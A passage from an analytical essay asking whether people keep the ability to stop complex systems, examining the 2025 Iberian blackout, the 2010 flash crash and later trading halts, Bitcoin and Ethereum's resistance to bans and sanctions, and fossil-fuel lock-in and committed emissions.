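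The Spanish case better supports Manheim's point about incentives. Resilience is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, so firms buy too little. A power station that disconnects early protects its own equipment but leaves the rest of the grid with higher voltage. Spanish rules also imposed no financial penalty on conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power.

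Manheim adds further conditions for collapse: people must be unable to go back to simpler systems, failures must either spread or have a common cause, and failures must be rare enough for systems to grow beyond repair before anything goes wrong. Grids do not meet this last condition well. UKERC reports one or two major outages a year worldwide, and people learn from them. After the 2003 blackout, the task force called for compulsory reliability rules, and the United States Congress provided for them in 2005. Manheim could answer that moderate improvements make failures rarer without ending them, so the next one hits a larger and more closely connected system. That may be right, but neither blackout shows it. Failures from which nobody recovered would support him best, and no grid failure has been of that kind.

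The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. These systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes another and there is little slack in which to intervene. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems are "normal" in the sense that, even if they are rare, they result from how the system is built, however careful its operators are. He also thought an organisation would struggle to run such a system, because handling unexpected interactions needs people on the spot who can work out what is happening, while tight coupling needs central command and rehearsed responses.

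The Spanish blackout fits Perrow's account better than the Ohio one. The Spanish operators followed an agreed protocol to stop the oscillations, which raised the voltage, and this is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow had in mind. The Ohio blackout involved a simpler failure, because trees that should have been trimmed were not. But Perrow's account concerns a whole class of accidents, so it allows that people could have prevented any particular one. It is doubtful that tight coupling is a fixed property of a grid, since wider voltage margins would loosen it.

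### Stopping without being able to restart

Nobody meant to stop the Iberian grid, but it collapsed 27 seconds after the first disconnection near Granada. The operators lost control in the sense that Chin and colleagues define, because for most of a day they could not achieve their goal of supplying electricity. But what they had lost was the ability to keep the grid running. A government that wanted to switch the grid off could do so easily, but would then struggle to deal with more than 50 million people without power.

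If people could switch off a power grid but never restart it, it seems right to say that they would have lost control of their electricity supply, since a goal they used to reach would be out of reach for good. They would also have a strong reason never to switch the grid off, even if it was doing serious harm. This would support the superorganism argument's missing premise, that every way of stopping the system does more damage than people can bear. So the ability to restart a system is part of what makes stopping it a real option.

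Real grids are not like this, so far as anyone has tested them. Spain and Portugal recovered in less than a day. They had help from France and Morocco, but Spain's eight islands show that some plants can start without it. A collapse of the whole continental European grid would be harder to recover from, because fewer neighbours could supply power. The blackout might also outlast the batteries and diesel fuel that telephones and control rooms rely on, and each further hour of delay would then make the restart more difficult. Nobody has ever had to restart that grid from nothing. The panel recommends realistic tests of black-start plants every three years, which would at least identify those that fail on the first attempt, as both of Portugal's did.

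## The flash crash of 2010: markets faster than their supervisors

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, an episode now called the flash crash. As in Spain in 2025, the failure happened faster than people could respond. Spain's automatic defences acted quickly enough but could not correct high voltage, whereas one exchange in 2010 had an automatic stop that suited the problem.

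Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. The times and trading figures below come from their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### Thirteen minutes, then five seconds

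The crash began with E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if share prices fall. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and all traded on one electronic platform owned by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 an investment company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold them all in about twenty minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts,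 using a combination of manual trading and programs that factored in price and time.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41 through 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell by 3 per cent in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts back and forth but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

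At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had programs that shut off after a large price move so that staff could check the data for errors. Some of these firms then left the market. Sell orders kept arriving and met only "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post to satisfy a duty always to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled over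 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

### How working programs produced a crash

None of these programs malfunctioned. The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which it often is. But traders were passing the same contracts around, which raised volume without any new demand. The program responded by selling faster, which gave the traders more contracts to pass around.

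A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to h contracts of trading, including its own sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + hS)

If buyers keep what they buy, h is 1 and sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. They settle at about 1,640 if h is 5 and at 9,000 if h is 10. If h is 12, they never settle, because each contract sold in one minute leads to the sale of more than one in the next. The quantity 0.09h works like the reproduction number in an epidemic. It can rise above 1 without any change to the selling program if other programs trade with one another more often.

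But the selling program could not have caused the crash alone. It had sold about 35,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading. It sold roughly the other 40,000 in the six minutes afterwards, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were rising. By then there were enough buyers, so the program did little harm.

Its owner can still be criticised for placing a $4 billion sell order without a minimum price on a volatile day, but the mistake was easy to avoid, and the company had avoided it before. In this sense the parts were manageable, as the superorganism argument requires.

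### The dispute over causes

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The regulators nevertheless gave the large sale a central role. They did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm pointed out in its defence that its order made up only about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported. But that total includes contracts that changed hands many times. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 sales exceeded the difference between the two.

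*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined the part high-frequency traders played, using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. The researchers classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders by their behaviour on the earlier days, and measured how their holdings moved with prices from second to second. This relationship was the same during the crash as before it, but it changed for slower intermediaries. The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. A 2014 version of the study concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else.

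This finding is some of the best evidence in the episode for the superorganism argument. A regulator who had studied these traders on 5 May would have seen the behaviour that helped to drive prices down on 6 May, and would have had no reason to object to it. But the study does not independently confirm the regulators' account, because Kirilenko and colleagues note that the official report drew on an early version of their analysis, and all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. They also mention a disagreement about the large sale. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade at once at the going price, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do.

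Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. According to the criminal complaint, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-minis from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. These are almost certainly Chicago times, in which case he stopped about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

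Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He had already spent four months in a London jail. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government catch other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

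Sarao's guilt does not show that he caused the crash by himself. If he had, the links between programs would explain little of it. The CFTC's complaint lists twelve days on which his tactics allegedly moved prices, including the two days before the crash, yet the flash crash happened on only one of the twelve. His orders probably made a fragile market worse, but the crash depended as much on the large sale, the nervous buyers and the fast traders.

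### Price moves too fast for people

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, published in revised form in 2013, covers much shorter events. Johnson's team searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the whole market.

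Johnson and colleagues claimed that the market's behavior changes abruptly at these speeds. The sizes of crashes lasting less than about 650 milliseconds, and of upward spikes lasting less than about 950, followed a different pattern from those of longer events. They interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They attributed the change to crowding, in which programs that must act within milliseconds can take in very little information, so they have few strategies to choose from and many make the same trade at the same moment.

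If this is right, it is a real threshold with a plausible mechanism. But the researchers inferred it from prices, which do not show who traded or why. A single very large order placed when few offers are available can also produce ten falls in a row, because the exchange's computer matches it with one offer after another almost instantly, without any program having to react to another. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) give this objection some support in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They compared such events across several years and found that liquidity, the supply of standing offers to trade, played the dominant role. They agree that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene, but a shortage of offers can explain many of these events without a new all-machine phase.

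The market also survived all 18,520 events. People cannot control a price within half a second, but they rarely need to. This lack of control would matter only if such events regularly joined into longer ones, and the count alone does not show whether they do.

### Automatic limits

On 6 May the US share market already had a rule for halting all trading, but a fall of almost 1,000 points was too small to trigger it. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2012 it approved two more changes, which its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes. One, "limit up-limit down", prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price. The other lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day before 3:25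 p.m. The flash crash would have triggered this halt, since the main indices were already down over 4 per cent before they fell another 5 or 6.

The new limits were severely tested on 24 August 2015. Before the share market opened at 9:30, E-mini futures had already fallen by 5 per cent, the most the rules allowed at that hour, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of many shares. These delays disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but this is hard when they don't know what the basket is worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that nearly half of the shares held by such funds did not start trading at the New York opening.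 Fund prices plunged, setting off 1,278 trading halts.

So a halt in one place can cause disorder in another, as when power plants disconnected in Spain. The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though it trades on a different exchange.

Later shocks tested the limits to different degrees. On the evening of 5 December 2018, the CME paused its share-index futures several times for ten seconds, and said that the pauses had prevented even harder falls (investingLive, *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent rule halted the whole US share market for fifteen minutes on four days. On 16 March, one of those days, the S&P 500 still finished about 12 per cent down. In April 2025, after the US government announced sweeping tariffs,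 the index lost almost 5 per cent one day and 6 per cent the next, but did not reach the 7 per cent limit. These cases suggest that a pause helps most when prices fall because programs are reacting to one another, and less when investors have a good reason to sell, since that reason remains after the pause.

### One stop or many

For several minutes on 6 May 2010, people had lost the ability to steer prices, but they could still stop trading. At 2:45:28 the exchange's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, following a rule that staff had programmed in advance. The rule required a pause if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent, beyond its last level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. The pause gave buyers enough time to return, although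 staff could not have met and made a decision that quickly.

Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC come back to the flash crash* reported that Craig Donohue, the CME's chief executive, credited the pause with helping the market find buyers. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the price might have recovered without the pause, but the regulators reached much the same view and the timing supports them.

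The pause could work because every E-mini trade went through one platform, so trading stopped for everyone at once and nobody could sell into an empty market. Share trading was spread across several exchanges and many private firms, which stopped one at a time. Each firm that withdrew to protect itself left fewer buyers for the sell orders still arriving. Consistent with this, a study by Madhavan, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that the exchange-traded funds that sold at stub-quote prices tended to be those whose trading was most scattered.

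A market may recover even without a shared mechanism for halting trading. In the flash crash, most share prices recovered within about 15 minutes, once people had checked their data and seen that a sound company could not be worth a cent. Recovery alone would not have compensated people who had already sold at such prices, but they got their shares back because the exchanges and FINRA had the authority to cancel trades. Nobody has that authority on Bitcoin and Ethereum, so a person who sells something for a cent by mistake gets it back only if the buyer agrees to return it.

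## Bitcoin and Ethereum: systems built without an off switch

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since 2009 without a company, head office or central computer. Ethereum, which started in 2015, is a similar network that can also run programs. They are the clearest existing examples of systems that no single actor can stop. Governments have tried to stop parts of both, with little lasting success, but users have reversed past events on these networks at least three times.

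### What keeps a blockchain running

A blockchain is a ledger of which thousands of computers keep their own copies. Bitcoin's works roughly like this:

1. Someone who wants to make a payment announces it to the network, with a digital signature to prove that the coins are hers.
2. Miners, who run specialised computers, gather recent payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses.
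3. The first miner to solve it publishes the block and receives new bitcoins, plus fees from the people making payments.
4. The other computers check the block against the rules and add it to their copies.
5. If two valid versions of the ledger are in circulation, the computers follow the one that took more computing work to produce.

There are so many copies that destroying a thousand would lose nothing. Mining also pays well. A block appears about every ten minutes and currently earns its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $200,000 at mid-2026 prices.

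The last rule makes it hard to rewrite the ledger. An attacker who wants to undo a payment has to produce a rival version and overtake everyone else. If he has a share q of the computing power and starts z blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is

[q/(1 − q)]ᶻ

as long as q is below one half. With 10 per cent of the computing power and six blocks to make up, he has about one chance in 530,000. With 40 per cent he has about 9 per cent, and with more than half he is certain to succeed eventually. Even then he could not spend other people's coins, because he lacks their keys, but he could undo recent payments and keep out new ones.

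Bitcoin's software also adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks. If half the computing power leaves, blocks take twenty minutes instead of ten until the next adjustment makes the puzzle half as hard. A miner who had 1 per cent of the computing power now has 2 per cent, so she earns twice as many coins for the same electricity. Every closure therefore raises the reward for miners who stay or who start up elsewhere. Haff thought survival was a purpose of the technosphere. Bitcoin has a mechanism that helps to replace lost computing power, but a person designed it, and it works by paying people.

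Ethereum also relied on mining until September 2022. Since then it has relied on validators, who put down a deposit of its currency, ether, and take turns adding blocks.

### China bans mining

China was the largest mining country until 2021, when the government banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining. It cited financial stability and energy conservation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Analysts measure the network's computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December computing power had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

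On its worst day, the network had less than a third of the computing power it regained by December. Analysts infer these figures from how quickly blocks appear, which depends partly on luck. The common estimate that the ban removed about half of the network's power relies on longer averages. Some of the move abroad also began before the crackdown. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) reported that China's share had already been falling for some time.

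Many miners moved to countries that allowed mining. The United States' share of the world's mining power rose from 10.55 per cent in January 2021 to 37.84 per cent a year later. Other miners seem to have stayed in China. The country's reported share was zero in July and August 2021 but 22.29 per cent in September, and Cambridge Judge Business School doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. More probably, some miners had kept working in China after the ban, concealing their location behind foreign internet connections, and then became less cautious.

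Mining continues in China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by a mining services company, estimates China's share in mid-2026 at 12.2 per cent, third behind the United States and Russia. This is about 115 EH/s, twice the world total on its lowest day in 2021, though machines have become much faster since. In a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025), the research firm CryptoQuant estimated China's share at 15 to 20 per cent, and a Chinese lawyer, Liu Honglin, said that "you simply cannot stop such activities completely".

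That may be true, but governments don't completely stop burglary either. China fell from first place to third in Bitcoin mining, and Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing hidden mining there. The ban didn't shrink Bitcoin for long, mainly because it applied only in China.

Mining has stopped more abruptly where the electricity or the internet failed. Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China and had about 18 per cent of the world's mining power by August 2021. Power cuts later that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners there to suspend operations. In Iran, mining power fell from roughly 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes damaged energy infrastructure in February 2026, and it had not recovered by the summer. In Venezuela, mining grew by a fifth in one quarter of 2026, although the government had just reaffirmed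 a total ban. Most of the mining there is apparently the state's own, so the growth is little evidence of whether a government that wanted to end mining could do it.

### Sanctions against a program

The United States tried to stop Tornado Cash, a program that runs on Ethereum. Anyone can look up every payment on a blockchain, so people who want privacy sometimes use a mixer like Tornado Cash, which pools many users' money. A user might deposit 100 ether, receive a secret password and later withdraw 100 ether to a new account. The transfer is easy to trace if she is the only user, but very hard to trace if thousands of people use the same pool.

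On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) announced a ban on Americans dealing with the mixer. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion probably includes a good deal of lawful use, because the three thefts the Treasury named total only about $560 million, and less than a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering.

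That estimate for mixers comes from Willett (2024), the appeals court ruling against the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Willett also explains that the developers could at first change the programs that run the pools, but permanently gave up that ability in 2020 in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. They can no longer alter or remove the pools, even if a government orders them to.

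The Treasury wrote that the ultimate goal of sanctions is "to bring about a positive change in behavior". That is a reasonable goal for people. The developers still controlled some optional parts of the service, but nobody could change the pools in response to the sanctions. Willett notes that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Lawful American users had much more reason to obey the sanctions than the hackers did.

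After the sanctions, many of the firms that assembled Ethereum's blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions, but this did little more than delay them. If 80 per cent of validators leave out a transaction and the rest accept it, it waits for an average of five turns of twelve seconds each, or about a minute. If 99 per cent leave it out, it waits about twenty minutes. To keep it out permanently, a majority would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained it.

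The sanctions could still make the mixer less effective without stopping it, because a mixer hides each user among the others. If lawful users stay away, the remaining ones become easier to trace. The authorities could also act against the people who built it. Dutch police arrested one developer, and American prosecutors charged two others.

In November 2024 the court held that the unchangeable pools were not "property", because nobody can own them, and that the Treasury therefore could not block them. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* recounts that the sanctions nevertheless stayed in place until the Treasury lifted them on 21 March 2025. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It had lost partly because of the wording of a 1977 law, which Willett suggested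 Congress might update. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* adds that the court left open whether the government could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. But the pools kept working throughout the more than two and a half years that the sanctions were in force, and a better law would not have stopped them.

### When users agreed to go back

On 15 August 2010 someone exploited an error in Bitcoin's software to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow no more than 21 million. Developers released a corrected version within hours. Computers that installed it rejected the faulty block and every block miners had built on it. Within a day the corrected ledger had overtaken the other one, and the false coins disappeared along with the rejected blocks.

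The second reversal happened in March 2013, when a new version of the software accepted a block that older versions rejected, and the ledger split in two. The new version had more computing power behind it, so it should have won under the usual rule. But many exchanges and merchants still used the old one, and the developers asked miners to return to it. The operators of the largest groups of miners agreed to override the rule, even though they lost the rewards for the blocks they abandoned. The split lasted about six hours, during which one customer spent roughly $10,000 twice.

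Ethereum's reversal was more controversial. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and it had raised about $150 million. The program paid out money before recording the payment, which let a thief claim the same money repeatedly. In June 2016 the thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, but the fund's rules prevented its withdrawal for about four weeks. In July most users installed software that moved the ether to a place where the investors could reclaim it. Some users objected that nobody should overrule a program after the fact and kept using the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, which still runs.

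All three reversals worked because a small number of people could agree and the rest had good reason to follow. A few developers wrote the software that almost everyone used, a few groups of miners had most of the computing power, and the exchanges decided which version they would trade. Agreement isn't automatic, however. In 2017 a mistake froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of the Parity wallet, and the Ethereum community declined to recover the funds.

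The DAO case also qualifies Willett's description of the Tornado Cash pools as beyond anyone's control. No single person or government can change them, but if most of Ethereum's users installed software that disabled the pools, the pools would stop working on the version of Ethereum that most people use. The Treasury lacked the users' agreement. The users who reversed the DAO theft were protecting the value of their ether, but many users would see disabling a privacy tool as a threat to that value.

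### What it would take to stop them

A government that wanted to shut down Bitcoin would do better to target what miners need than to target the ledger. Miners need electricity, an internet connection, and chips from a handful of manufacturers. They also need buyers for their coins, because they pay for electricity in ordinary money. Most people buy and sell coins through exchanges, which are companies with offices and bank accounts.

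Lower rewards do reduce mining. The price of a bitcoin fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, while companies building AI data centres competed for miners' sites and power. Philpot estimates that the network shrank by 12 per cent from its peak, to about 940 EH/s, which means it lost more computing power than all of China's miners now have. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (2026) puts the network at about the same level in early October, but warns that the figures for individual countries are estimates. Low rewards alone might never shut the network down, though, because the puzzle becomes easier as miners leave, and a much smaller network could keep running on a few enthusiasts' machines.

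A sudden shutdown would be harder to survive. If 99 per cent of the computing power disappeared just after an adjustment, a block would take almost 17 hours, and the next adjustment would be nearly four years away. Users would have to agree on new software to get Bitcoin working again.

Governments could also take the machines over instead of switching them off. By Philpot's estimates, the United States, Russia and China together have about 66 per cent of the computing power. If they seized it and acted together, they could produce blocks faster than everyone else and leave them all empty, so no payments would go through. Users might respond by adopting software that ignored those blocks or changed the puzzle miners have to solve, and it is hard to say who would win. Nobody has tried this. The three governments cooperate on little, and the United States has had a motive to protect Bitcoin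 since March 2025, when President Trump ordered the creation of a national Bitcoin reserve.

Schmalzried (2025), in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity*, presents blockchains as a possible step towards a mature and balanced global superorganism, though he says that his analogies are not empirical proof. There is a more ordinary explanation for why blockchains are hard to stop: many computers hold copies, the people who run them are rewarded, and miners can work in many countries. The density of links to other systems explains little of it. Tornado Cash became unchangeable because its developers chose to give up control, which did not require connecting it to anything else. Ethereum and Ethereum Classic had the same design and history until July 2016, but Classic's currency was worth far less, so it attracted much less computing power. In 2019 and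 again in 2020, attackers gathered enough computing power to rewrite parts of Classic's ledger.

Society also doesn't depend on Bitcoin in the way the superorganism argument requires. Each miner's machines are easy to unplug, and if they all stopped tomorrow, holders would lose roughly $1.2 trillion at mid-2026 prices, but shops would still have food and power stations would still run.

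## Fossil energy: a system that can be stopped only slowly

People could do without Bitcoin tomorrow, but not without coal, oil and gas, which supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Writers who think that a superorganism already exists usually mean the economy that burns these fuels. Governments can close any particular mine or power station, but it is unclear whether people can still give up the system as a whole.

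### How the fuels came to need each other

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine. It burned so much coal that few people other than mine owners could afford to run one. Draining the mines let miners dig deeper, and as engineers improved the engine it became worth using elsewhere. By 1825 a steam locomotive was hauling coal from the Durham pits to the river at Stockton. Railways needed iron and later steel. Ironmakers smelted the iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, and railways carried the coal.

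Later technologies joined these loops. Oil wells need steel pipe, and cars need steel, petrol and roads surfaced with bitumen, a residue of oil refining. Trains took coal to power stations, and electricity came to power mines and refineries. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, farmers spread it with diesel tractors, and lorries take away the harvest.

A few of these links are tight enough to cause the back-and-forth failures described in the model of interdependent networks. During the February 2021 freeze in Texas, grid operators saved the grid by cutting power to large areas and, with them, to some of the equipment that moves natural gas. Less gas then reached the power stations that burn it. Most of the links act more slowly. They matter because anyone who wants to give up one fuel has to deal with several industries at once.

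### Lock-in, momentum and institutions

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how an inferior technology can stay dominant. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt them.

Suppose people buy cars one after another. A petrol car is worth 10 to the first buyer, and each petrol car already sold adds 1, because filling stations and mechanics follow the customers. An electric car is worth 4 to the first buyer, but each electric car already sold adds 3. The first buyer chooses petrol, which makes petrol worth 11 to the second, and later buyers choose petrol too. After ten sales, the next buyer gets 20 from a petrol car and still 4 from an electric one. If the first ten had all bought electric cars, she would get 34 from an electric car.

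A government can get out of this by paying the next few buyers to choose electric. The first needs 16, the second only 13 because one electric car is already on the road, and the next four need 10, 7, 4 and 1. The seventh chooses electric without payment, so the programme costs 51 in total. If the government waits until twenty people have bought petrol cars, it has to pay nine buyers a total of 126. The programme's cost therefore rises faster the longer the government waits, although no single sale raises it sharply.

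Something similar happened with solar panels. In the 2000s Germany and several other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which nobody would otherwise have bought. Manufacturers expanded, and the price of panels has since fallen by more than 90%.

The historian Thomas Hughes called a related effect technological momentum. During the First World War the German company BASF built huge works that made ammonia for explosives by combining gases under high pressure. After the war the company still had the engineers and equipment, so it looked for other uses for them and went on to make methanol, and later petrol from coal. Hughes thought that a society can shape a technical system fairly easily when it is young, but only with difficulty when it is old. He thought a strong enough outside force could still redirect an old system, so he did not regard such systems as autonomous.

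In 2000 Gregory Unruh applied such ideas to fossil fuels and coined the term "carbon lock-in". He argued that technologies and institutions lock each other in. For example, in 1956 the United States Congress set aside fuel taxes for building highways. More driving raised more tax, which paid for more roads, which encouraged more driving. Unruh considered carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent.

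### An economy that nobody directs

The ecological economist Nate Hagens goes further in *Economics for the future* (2020), calling the world economy a "mindless, energy hungry" superorganism. He compares it to a flock of starlings. Each bird copies its neighbours, avoids collisions and flies towards the centre, and the flock takes shapes that no bird intended. Similarly, people cooperate to earn money, follow the customs around them and spend what they earn on comfort. Almost everything they buy takes energy, so together they use more and more of it, although no politician or billionaire is in charge.

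Hagens builds on the work of the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall, who trace this pattern back to the first farmers. Farmers could grow more than they ate. The surplus fed people who did other work, and societies came to organise themselves around producing it. Duncan and Krall's *New Ecological Economics*, an interview with Krall, also treats the agricultural revolution as the turning point.

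Fossil fuels made the surplus far larger. Hagens estimates that a barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 in a day, so the barrel equals more than eleven years of labour. He reduces this to four and a half years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently than machines do.

Debt is the other driving force in his account. An oil company can borrow to drill expensive wells now, but its field then declines faster. Hagens also argues that banks create the money they lend but not the interest on it, so the economy has to grow for borrowers to repay. This conclusion is doubtful because the same money can pay interest more than once. If a baker pays interest in instalments and the bank's staff and owners spend each instalment on bread, the baker can use that money for the next one. Japan's economy has hardly grown since the 1990s, yet its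 government now carries debt of more than twice annual output. Growth makes debts easier to carry, which gives governments a motive to pursue it but does not make it a requirement.

Competition between societies may be a better explanation. In the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) imagine cultures that refused to plough because it meant beating an ox all day, and so lost out to their neighbours. The blog Do the Math applies the same reasoning to fossil fuels and concludes that people never really chose them. This explains well why the fuels spread, but if competition forces people to adopt whatever gives them an advantage, it will also force them to abandon coal once something else is cheaper.

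Hagens doesn't expect growth to last. Like Haff, he believes the system will run short of what it needs, and that people will not stop it on purpose. Hagens thinks the shortage will be of cheap energy and credit.

### Garrett's constant

The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett makes a more exact claim. He defines the world's wealth, W, as the sum of everything the economy has ever produced, adjusted for inflation, and holds that energy use, E, is always proportional to it. With the constant that Hagens quotes,

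E = 0.0097 × W

where E is in watts and W in 1990 dollars. Energy use of 17 trillion watts then corresponds to wealth of about $1,750 trillion. Every further trillion dollars of output permanently adds about 10 billion watts. Since W rises whenever the economy produces anything, energy use can fall only if something destroys existing wealth.

Energy researchers, including Danny Cullenward and Lee Schipper, rejected the theory soon after Garrett published it. The constant is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum over all of history rises slowly and smoothly, and so did energy use in the decades Garrett measured. Their ratio could have stayed nearly the same without any law connecting them. Single countries also don't follow the rule. Garrett can answer that countries trade with one another and that the rule covers only the world as a whole, but then he has only one case to test it on.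 Even if he is right, the formula limits how much energy people use but doesn't determine which fuel it comes from.

### What existing equipment will emit

A society could leave fossil fuels without scrapping anything by waiting for its equipment to wear out. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers that existed in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 before they wore out. The estimate assumes that owners use equipment as they have in the past, keeping a power station for about 40 years and a car for about 15. A 2010 estimate of these committed emissions was roughly 500 billion tonnes, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used a figure of about 660 billion in its 2022 report.

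That was already more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes the world could emit from 2018 onward and still have at least an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Power stations that companies had planned or begun to build would add another 188 billion tonnes.

These emissions are less certain than the word "committed" implies. The researchers' estimates range from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how hard people run the equipment. Retiring power stations and industrial plant five years early would avoid 70 to 100 billion tonnes, but the burden would be very unequal. China accounts for 41 per cent of the total, and its coal plants were on average 11 years old, against almost 40 in the United States. A typical Chinese owner who closed a plant would therefore lose nearly three-quarters of its expected life, while a typical American owner would lose almost none.

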